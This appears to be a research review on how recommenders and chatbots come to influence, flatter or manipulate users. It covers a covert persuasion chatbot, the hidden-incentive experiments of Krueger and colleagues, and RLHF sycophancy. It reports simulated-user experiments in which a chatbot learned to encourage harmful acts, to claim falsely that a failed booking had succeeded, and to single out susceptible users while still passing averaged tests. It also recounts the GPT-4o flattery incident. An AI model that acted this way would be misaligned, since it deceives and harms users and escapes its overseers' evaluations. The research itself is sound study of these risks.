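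The algorithm shifted opinions but had no detectable effect on party loyalty or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. This counts against what Russell claims about extremes. Moving a group to the right can also make some of its members more moderate.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce polarisation by using a browser extension to change the ranking of people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Participants got one of five alternative rankings or, in the control group, their usual feeds. Some of the rankings promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from reliable sources. Across all 9,386 participants, the new rankings reduced polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap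 between people's ratings of the two parties on a 100-point scale narrowed by about 1.5 points, whereas it has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year in recent decades. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform could have a larger effect, partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers. They also report that an earlier experiment, which moved hostile political posts down people's feeds on X for ten days, had a similar effect of 2.1 points.

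### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A feed algorithm may affect opinions without anyone intending it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a system designed to change people's minds in secret. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic could come up naturally. Others used the ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

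Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for covert persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation.

The covert version rarely had a chance to raise basic income. Forty per cent of the people assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage economic discussions. When the chatbot did raise it, it typically spent about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But this limited exposure only partly explained the result. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings were no more persuaded than those with the fewest,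 even though they had more than twice as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI systems are highly persuasive in studies but that there is no evidence of this in ordinary use. The experiment by Velez and colleagues offers one reason: people seldom choose to have the kind of conversation that studies pay them to have. This reason applies less to feeds, because a feed doesn't have to wait for a suitable topic as a chatbot does. It chooses the topic and can return to it many times a day. Persuasion can also last for at least a few weeks. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, and a version that praised social media shifted their views by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

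### Who stays

Systems also affect how willing people are to keep using them. In the experiment on X, 82 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed used the platform at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological one. This five-point difference is about as large as the algorithm's effects on opinions. The covert chatbot had the opposite effect. Its users found it more biased and were less inclined to continue with it after the study, although they did not use it noticeably less during the eight weeks.

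Such differences could change who is left in the data after a few years. They would raise an accuracy score only if the people who left were harder to predict than those who stayed, and neither experiment tested this. Users who leave after noticing an attempt to persuade them could just as well be easier to predict.

### Is influence worth it to the system?

These experiments are evidence that what people see can change their opinions, usually by a small amount. They measured attitudes and platform use, not whether a model got better at forecasting the same people's clicks, so they don't show whether the changes make people easier to predict.

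Sceptics of Russell's claim accept that a sufficiently capable system could benefit from changing people, but doubt that current ones gain much from it. Matching recommendations better to people's existing tastes raises clicks immediately, while tastes change slowly and for many reasons unrelated to the system. Suppose better matching immediately raises the share of recommendations that people click on from 10 to 12 per cent, and content that changes tastes raises it steadily by one percentage point over eight weeks. During those eight weeks, matching adds two points on average and changing tastes adds only half a point, so a system that learns from the results will mostly learn to match.

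This argument depends on how long the influence continues. If tastes kept shifting at the same rate for a year, influence would add more than three points on average and overtake matching. The field experiments give little reason to expect such steady growth, and the covert chatbot's effect did not clearly increase from week to week. Random noise is a weaker objection for a large service. With ten million independent recommendations for each version, a live test can easily detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, but a test lasting a few weeks will miss changes that take a year.

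Even if a recommender did make its users more extreme, training might have favoured its behaviour for another reason. Angry political posts may get more clicks on the day they appear. Training would then favour them even if they didn't affect anyone's later preferences, and by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition the system would not be exploiting user tampering. To support the last part of Russell's claim, researchers would need to show that training favours such posts more strongly when they change people than when they don't. So far, only simulations come close to showing this.

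Some experiments with real people also found that influencing people does not always raise the score. With Stray and colleagues' rankings, which reduced polarisation, people spent 0.32 minutes more a day on X but 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit. Velez and colleagues compared the covert chatbot's replies with openly persuasive replies to the same messages, using a program that estimates which replies people prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher, so training a chatbot on those scores would have tended to discourage the open persuasion that changed people's minds.

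## When a learning algorithm acts on the incentive

Influencing users can raise a system's score even if the algorithm that trains the system never discovers this. Similarly, a model could get a perfect result on a test set, the records engineers use to judge it, by memorising them, but it doesn't because the training algorithm never sees those records. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a training algorithm likewise fails to discover that influencing users raises the score, and which changes to training allow it to do so.

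### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behaviour.

In the earlier example, accuracy rose when viewers with mixed tastes cancelled, so there is an incentive to drive them away. An algorithm that only fits each prediction to the click that follows gets no information about who cancels next month, so its training doesn't reflect that incentive. Training could reflect it if a procedure compared whole versions of the recommender by their accuracy after several months. Even then, the system might not learn to drive viewers away, because working out which recommendations do so may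 be too hard, or because other changes raise accuracy more.

It is therefore difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden. A recommender that doesn't change its users' tastes may be unable to learn to do so, or it may just need more training. To address this, Krueger and colleagues built tests so simple that any learner should act on the incentive if it is revealed.

Hiding an incentive doesn't rule out the behaviour, because a recommender with no incentive to change people's tastes can still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping preferences as they are, because people also change their minds after hearing good arguments, and a system shouldn't have an incentive to prevent that.

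### Two small tests

In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, A is exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for B every time adds about 0.25 to the error on B and removes the error on A, so the total falls to about 1.25. The learner gets a better score by predicting B badly, but the benefit comes one round later.

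The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current reward and takes a full point off the next one. A learner that always defects earns −½ per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues trained a *myopic learner*, which tries to improve only its immediate reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it fails the test, because it is giving up reward now to create better conditions later. A recommender would do the same if it showed a viewer things she rarely clicks on in order to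 make her more predictable next month.

Plain myopic training passed both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which engineers use to tune settings such as the size of each update. It trains many learners side by side. After a fixed number of rounds, it ranks them by score and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their settings and everything they have learned. It then makes small random changes to every learner's settings.

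With this addition, large populations often failed both tests, although neither the score nor the algorithm training each learner had changed. Failures were more common in larger populations and when rankings were more frequent. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to sacrifice its current score, and more frequent copying gives that learner more chances to spread.

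### Two ways to fail without looking ahead

Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. The simpler one is selection over a longer period than any single update covers. Suppose population-based training ranks the learners every ten rounds by their reward in the tenth. A learner that has cooperated throughout earns 0 in that round, while one that has defected throughout earns −½. The cooperator ranks higher because of its earlier moves, even though no update was based on future reward. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer layer of reinforcement learning that maximised total reward over the last T rounds. This also produced cooperation, but only when T was greater than one.

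Population-based training produced cooperation even when it ranked learners after every round. The proposed explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is probably receiving the better rewards that follow cooperation. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns ½ and is copied over one of the others. In the next round the copy earns ½, because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original earns −½, because it had defected. One round later both defectors earn −½ while the three cooperators still earn 0, so copying favours the cooperators.

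One experiment tested the effect of the correlation between successive moves on its own, using myopic Q-learning, which keeps a running average of the immediate reward from each action. The learner usually takes the action with the higher average, and takes a random action 10 per cent of the time. If its previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so the learner would defect. But the learner usually repeats its previous move, so most of its defections follow defections and earn −½, while most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0. Its averages can therefore make the two actions look about equally good. In three of five runs, the learner went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

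That result is fragile. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, ten failed. All of them started in a cooperative state with one artificial memory of a defection that had earned −½. Without this setup, Q-learning always learned to defect.

The correlation still matters for recommenders because it doesn't require delayed rewards or comparisons over months. If most viewers who get crime dramas today have been getting them for a year, the algorithm credits today's menu with clicks that a year of crime dramas helped produce.

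### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article to see whether the small tests predict behaviour in a more realistic setting. In each round, a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on something. Readers who like the top article become more likely to return. They also become slightly more interested in its topic, whether or not they liked that topic before. This last assumption is based on evidence that people find false stories more believable after seeing them once.

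The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which article a reader would click on. The researchers trained 20 of them at a time, each with its own copy of the site, and ran 20 trials with and without population-based training. In this experiment, population-based training meant only replacing the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones every ten rounds.

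Copying made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, and it made the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred rounds, one type of reader typically made up almost the whole audience.

Better recommendations may have caused some of the extra change, so it is more informative to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders trained with copying had changed their readers more than those trained without it, but at low accuracy they had changed them less. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly good recommenders can benefit from the incentive that copying reveals. A weak system that does not change its users is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave under the same training.

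The simulation can't show how much real readers would change, because the researchers programmed its readers to change. The results also depended on loyalty changing faster than interests. But the recommenders with and without copying faced the same rules, and the trials used matching random numbers, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding selection.

### Live tests and tuning

Live tests resemble the ranking step in these experiments. The training before them is often myopic. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that services commonly train an algorithm to predict the chance of a brief engagement, such as a click. But a live test that lasts several weeks may select a version whose earlier recommendations made later responses more favourable. This is an inference from the toy experiments, since Krueger and colleagues did not study a live service.

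The same reasoning applies to tuning. Engineers might search over possible learning algorithms, which they might describe as looking for a good learning rate, and score each algorithm by its total error during a trial period. Treutlein and Hudson point out in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that this search will favor algorithms that improve outcomes by influencing them.

Spotify provides evidence that live tests can reward methods aimed at changing habits, though in this case the aim was deliberate. *Impatient Bandits* describes a system based on the hypothesis that recommendations satisfy people in the long run by helping them form habits of listening to particular items. One of its models predicts how strong a listener's habit with an item will become. The method increased engagement with the app in repeated live tests.

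Accidental selection for influence is probably weaker. A live test usually compares a handful of versions, while the failures in the toy experiments were most common in large populations. If the service draws new groups at random for each test, the people an old version changed end up in both groups, so neither version gets credit for having changed them. Keeping the same people on the same version for a year would remove that protection, but it is also the best way to measure long-term effects.

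### Swapping the environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a deliberate form of this reshuffling, called *context swapping*. They train several learners in parallel, each with its own copy of the environment, and move every learner to a different copy after each round. If there are more copies than rounds between rankings, no learner returns to a copy before the next ranking.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still gives up half a point, but the full point it creates now goes to whichever learner takes its place. Because the ranking compares learners with one another, cooperating lowers a learner's position. Swapping cut failures in both tests to nearly the level of plain training and stopped Q-learning from settling into mostly cooperating. However, with ten learners and a ranking after every round, cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time.

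On the simulated news site, swapping had no significant effect on how much the recommenders with copying changed their readers. For those without copying, it mainly hindered learning. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies of the site become less alike as their readers change, so a good recommendation in one may be a bad one in another. In the small tests, by contrast, the intended answer is the same in every copy. A real recommender has to learn about a particular audience, but swapping keeps moving it to a different one.

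### How far ahead the system plans

Engineers can arrange training to hide incentives, or they can instead change the *horizon*, which is the number of future steps whose rewards the system tries to increase. A myopic learner has a horizon of one. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile earlier papers that disagreed about whether short or long horizons are safer.

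In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the first showing scores −100 points. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later showing scores +100. The system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, as a recommender trained on clicks effectively does, because each click reflects what the person wants at the time. If doing nothing scores zero, showing Bob the theories totals −100 points over one step, zero over two and +100 over three. Over three steps, influencing Bob therefore scores higher than doing nothing, even though he originally wanted never to see such content.

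Clickbait works the other way round. It attracts more engagement at first, but disappointed viewers then trust the recommendations less. Suppose an ordinary video earns 2 points per visit, while clickbait earns 4 on the first visit and 1 on each later visit. If the system has to keep to one kind of video, the totals are:

| Steps counted | Conspiracy theories | Doing nothing | Clickbait | Ordinary videos |
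|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 200 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

With these numbers, the system is rewarded for at least one of the two kinds of influence at every horizon. A system that counts one or two steps chooses clickbait, and one that counts three or more shows Bob conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

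Many reinforcement learners have no fixed cut-off. Instead, they multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. Influencing Bob indefinitely is then worth

−100 + 100(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ),

which is positive whenever γ is above one half. Setting γ to zero makes the learner myopic, as in the tests by Krueger and colleagues.

A longer horizon also allows kinds of influence that a shorter one rules out. If changing someone's mind takes 20 steps, a system that trains on only 10 steps at a time can't complete the process during training, so it can't learn that doing so raises its score.

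Carroll and colleagues consider cases where a person can have either of two sets of preferences and the system can cause a permanent switch from one to the other. They prove that if the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the switch than it could without it, then every best strategy influences the person once the horizon is long enough. This holds however much reward the system loses at first by causing the switch. For example, if the switch loses 100 points at first and then adds only 0.01 points per step, the system still earns more in total by causing it once the horizon exceeds about 10,000 steps.

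The theorem is about what would maximise the reward, so it doesn't guarantee that a real learner would find that strategy. It also doesn't establish whether the influence is bad. A language teacher, for example, changes what a pupil enjoys reading. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with what would have happened if the system had done nothing, but it isn't obvious what doing nothing would mean for a service that has to show people something.

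No choice of horizon removes all incentives for influence. A long horizon takes into account both the gains from slow persuasion and the losses from clickbait, while a short one leaves out both. A short horizon may also make the system less useful, and the experiments with population-based training show that training can undo it even when the stated goal stays the same. For these reasons, Carroll and colleagues focus on the objective instead of the horizon and compare eight options.

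### The Predict-O-Matic dispute

Training might reward a recommender for influencing people, because it chooses what they see. It is less obvious that a system trained only to make accurate predictions would learn to influence events. The researcher Abram Demski raised the question in 2019 in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story in which a company's staff argue about what their powerful forecasting machine will do. One worry is that when several predictions would each come true if announced, the machine will determine what happens by choosing which one to announce.

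*The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John Maxwell, 2019) argues that a learning algorithm would not act on this incentive by default. The algorithm treats data about itself like any other data, so the machine might know that Predict-O-Matic exists without giving it special treatment. Maxwell compares the machine with a stock analyst who is about to publish a column calling a share overvalued. The analyst may realise that the column would make investors sell, and so look for a different column that would remain true after publication. This search goes beyond ordinary prediction, and a machine would need extra machinery to do it. The machine also can't use its own answer as an input while it is still working that answer out.

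Evan Hubinger, another AI researcher, replied that training tends to favour simple models. A model with enough information about itself would contain its prediction process twice, once as the process it uses and once as part of its description of the world, unless one copy served both purposes. A single copy would be simpler, and would give the machine the self-knowledge that Maxwell thought it would lack. Maxwell objected that a program doesn't automatically understand itself, just as people don't understand neuroscience merely because they have brains.

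Lukas Finnveden traced much of the disagreement to different assumptions about training. Finnveden agreed that a machine that learns from a fixed log of past cases probably wouldn't learn to look for self-fulfilling predictions. But if engineers update the machine according to how its predictions about the future turn out, a version that finds self-fulfilling predictions will score well, and training may select it. Maxwell considered this closer to reinforcement learning than to the design in question. Finnveden answered that engineers might set up such training while believing they were doing ordinary supervised learning.

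Demski added that self-fulfilling predictions can emerge without any part of the machine searching for them. Suppose a person often asks the machine what she will do and tends to follow the answer. Her behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next answers make her more regular still. Her behaviour and the machine's answers settle into a stable pattern without her intending it.

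In Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical version, a machine predicts A or B in each round. If it predicts A, A happens 99 per cent of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. The machine is designed on the false assumption that its predictions have no effect. It estimates how often each outcome occurs and predicts each one that often. If it predicts A half the time, A happens only 49.5 per cent of the time, so its estimate for A falls and it predicts A less often. Kosoy argues that it ends up predicting B every time, which earns a perfect score, even though it never compares the scores for A and B.

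How quickly this happens depends on how the machine learns. If it retrains only on a large batch of recent outcomes, the share of A falls by 1 per cent with each retraining and halves after about 69 retrainings. If it gives equal weight to all past outcomes, halving the share takes about 10³⁰ times as many rounds as it has already observed.

In a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), Maxwell accepted that a machine could arrive at self-fulfilling predictions without self-awareness. For example, its operators might keep asking the same question, each time telling it how people had responded to its last answer, until the answer stopped changing. Two machines that knew nothing about themselves could also arrive at such predictions together if each learned of the other's forecasts.

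Later work separates the question of whether a machine will make self-fulfilling predictions from the question of whether it will choose predictions to improve its score, which the debate had often combined. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the prediction with the best expected score is usually not self-fulfilling, because some exaggeration raises the expected score. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that scoring rules designed to reward honesty can reward experts for manipulating the world. A machine that fully pursued its score would therefore often go beyond choosing among self-fulfilling predictions and make false ones.

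Whether training leads to a gamed forecast depends on the algorithm, as Treutlein and Hudson explain. Once the outcome is known, an ordinary gradient update calculates how a slightly different prediction would have scored on that same outcome. It does not account for the possibility that a different prediction would have changed the outcome. In the example of the play, such updates lead to the honest forecast of 60 per cent. An algorithm that tries many forecasts and compares the scores they actually receive would instead end at 100 per cent. Q-learning and policy gradients, two common forms of reinforcement learning, can work this way if the engineers treat each forecast as an action.

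Finnveden was right that training a model on the consequences of its predictions can make them self-fulfilling, and Maxwell was right that ordinary gradient updates aren't computed by looking ahead to find a convenient outcome. Tests by Krueger and colleagues also showed that an otherwise ordinary predictor can start to steer outcomes once engineers select among copies of it.

Hubinger's argument is harder to settle with this evidence because the learners in those tests were far too small to contain a description of themselves. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that a model may learn to pursue something other than what its training rewarded, and that this might appear only when it is given new questions. Analysing the update rule can show which behaviour training reinforces, but learning how a large model reasons about the effects of its predictions requires studying the model itself.

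## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A recommender influences a viewer mainly by choosing what she sees. A chatbot writes the reply that its user rates, and that reply also influences her as she decides how to rate it. If she asks whether her business plan is sound, a flattering reply may get a better rating than an honest one, and may also leave her with a higher opinion of the plan. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users and endorse their views *sycophancy*.

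### From a reply to a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. They then fine-tune it on examples of good replies, written by people or by existing models. Preference training usually comes next. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

1. The model writes two or more replies to the same prompt.
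2. A paid rater or a user picks the better one. A service can also collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply.
3. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these judgements. It gives reply y to prompt x a score r(x, y). In the most common version, the logit formula for choices from a menu turns the scores of two replies into the probability that people prefer one to the other. A reply that scores half a point higher should therefore win 62 per cent of the time.
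4. The chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty discourages the chatbot from moving too far from its starting point.

The influence comes through the ratings used to train the reward model. The chatbot can't influence anyone during the last step, because nobody needs to read its replies then.

A chatbot can influence its own score within a single reply, because people rate a reply after reading it. Carroll and colleagues point out that RLHF may therefore reward a model for persuading raters by any available means, such as flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out information. The reward model learns that these features predict approval, and training the chatbot against the reward model then produces more of them. This doesn't require the chatbot to plan beyond the current reply.

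An early reply may also affect how a user rates later ones by changing her mood, her beliefs or what she does next. If training adds up the ratings over the whole conversation, it can credit the early reply with the later approval.

People who have been talking to the current version of a chatbot supply the ratings for the next one. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose reward model is based on a patient, Charlie, at a time when he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot encourages this thinking, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question it. New ratings from Charlie may not correct this, because by then he may sincerely want the encouragement.

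### Exploiting a bias and changing a mind

A chatbot can gain approval without changing what a user believes or wants. If she gives a thumbs-up whenever the chatbot agrees with her, a model that learns to agree gets more thumbs-up by exploiting a fixed bias. A chatbot can also influence the user herself, for example by convincing her with a confident but false explanation that a wrong answer is right. Her thumbs-up then depends on a belief that the reply gave her. Both cases count as steering, because the score rises through a change in the user's responses.

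Training can also exploit the reward model without changing the raters. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) explain in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that a reward model learns from limited data and may overvalue unfamiliar kinds of reply. Training then favours those replies, even though real raters would not have approved of them.

There is some evidence that preference training can make models mislead real raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead people into giving incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions.

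It may be impossible to tell from people's choices whether they are biased. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who learns by experience which of several options works best. If she mistakes half of all bad outcomes for good ones, an option that works 60 per cent of the time seems to her to work 80 per cent of the time. They prove that her choices follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose options really are that good, so observation alone cannot distinguish the two users. An observer who deliberately makes an option fail can detect some other biases, such as a user's tendency to discount bad news about an option she already believes in.

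### When preference training increases agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when the last step of RLHF makes a model agree more with false beliefs. The paper treats the raters' preferences as fixed, so its analysis covers exploiting a bias but not changing what people think.

For a prompt that expresses a false belief, let A be 1 if the reply endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Let β measure how strongly training pushes towards high reward. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues prove that the rate of agreement changes by

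Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z, where Z is the average of e^(βr).

Both the covariance and the average are over the replies the model would have written before this training. Agreement therefore rises exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(βr) among those replies.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30 per cent of the time, and agreeing replies always score half a point more than corrections. Training raises the rate of agreement to 41 per cent if β is 1, 54 per cent if β is 2 and 76 per cent if β is 4. The raters preferred agreement only 62 per cent of the time, so strong training can exaggerate their preference. Training has much less effect when the model already gets the fact right reliably. If it had originally agreed with the false belief only 1 per cent of the time, a β of 2 would raise this to less than 3 per cent.

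When β is small, a simpler *mean-gap condition* applies: agreement rises if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections. Under stronger training, a few extreme scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreeing replies then average only 0.5. With β at 0.1, the rate of agreement falls from 30 to 29 per cent, but with β at 1 it rises to 71 per cent, because the training strongly favours the rare reply that scores 5.

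Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap in average reward to the raters. If the reward model can represent their preferences exactly, it gives agreeing replies a higher average reward when the average log-odds of preferring agreement to correction are positive. (The log-odds of a probability P are the logarithm of P/(1 − P).) It isn't enough for raters to prefer agreement in most comparisons. If they choose the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction.

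Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative.

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing replies and m₀ is its average over corrections. In the first example λ is half a point, which cancels the advantage of agreeing. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop agreement from rising, this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary training. But it doesn't reduce agreement below the original 30 per cent. It also requires a program to detect when a reply endorses a false belief, and training may exploit that program's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

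The researchers measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested or insisted on a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each, and scored the replies with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, and correction did on the rest. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

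A rater may prefer a reply that agrees with the user because she shares the user's mistake. This is most likely when she is the user, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as happens when a chatbot's user gives a thumbs-up.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a model directly on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and judged its replies. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, and the best-rated ones got a thumbs-up while the worst-rated got a thumbs-down. Training then made the chatbot more likely to write replies like the approved ones, and the updated version held the next round of conversations.

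| Setting | What won approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful the user already wanted to do | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed, which users couldn't see | To claim success, or to talk users out of the trip |
| Advice on a harmful act | The act itself, because users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated later replies higher | To leave out the drawbacks |
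| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot mostly exploited wishes and opinions users already had. In the other two settings, it gained approval by changing what users believed or did. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Several Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also behaved much worse after the same kind of training.

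Not every user would reward such behaviour, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. The chatbot saw a short description of each user. Susceptible users seemed gullible or over-dependent on the therapist, while the rest seemed independent and gave better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to behave properly with everyone else. It still did this when the descriptions did not say the susceptible users were gullible.

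The size of the susceptible group matters so little because the chatbot can treat its members differently from other users. Suppose that encouraging a harmful habit gains one point from a susceptible user and loses one point from anyone else. Encouraging everybody would lower the average score by 0.96 points, but encouraging only the susceptible 2 per cent would raise it by 0.02 without losing points from other users.

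Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect with tests that average over ordinary prompts. When 2 per cent of the users in training were susceptible, the chatbot scored about the same as the original model on standard measures of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved some of these scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up to three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped falsely claiming success and more often steered users away from booking, a subtler form of deception.

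These experiments are better evidence about training than about people. The researchers chose settings in which they expected problems, wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation, and acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiments can't show how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, or how reliably a model could recognise those users. They also don't show what longer planning would add. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps of a conversation, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

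### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, even though users had approved of it. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began restoring the old version three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

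The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies.

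Most of the tests before release looked good, and a small group of users in a live test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive response. Its live tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Such a test was poorly suited to catching flattery learned from thumbs-up ratings, since a reply that wins approval by flattery does well in both the training and the test.

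In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The company published no figures that separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of the other changes. Its account is consistent with the update exploiting users' taste for agreement, but doesn't establish whether the update changed what they believed.

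OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over such problems even when live tests looked good. It later trained against sycophancy directly. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, notes that GPT-5's documentation describes a reward signal aimed at sycophancy.

### Where sycophancy comes from

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, gives a smaller role to preference training, which many researchers had assumed was the main cause of sycophancy. It first measured, in three collections of human judgements, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Raters often favoured agreement most when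 the user was right. When users made mistaken moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to capture a range of values.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three tests. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In the test with the largest rise, one model sided with the user's stated opinions 72 per cent of the time after its initial training, 85 per cent after fine-tuning on example replies and 92 per cent after preference training.

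These findings fit the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which preference training can increase or decrease agreement and has more effect on a model that already agrees fairly often. They also don't rule out that human approval contributed to agreement in the earlier stages. Developers often fine-tune on replies written by existing models, and if those models learned from people's ratings, some of the raters' preference for agreement may pass to the new model. Yang and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

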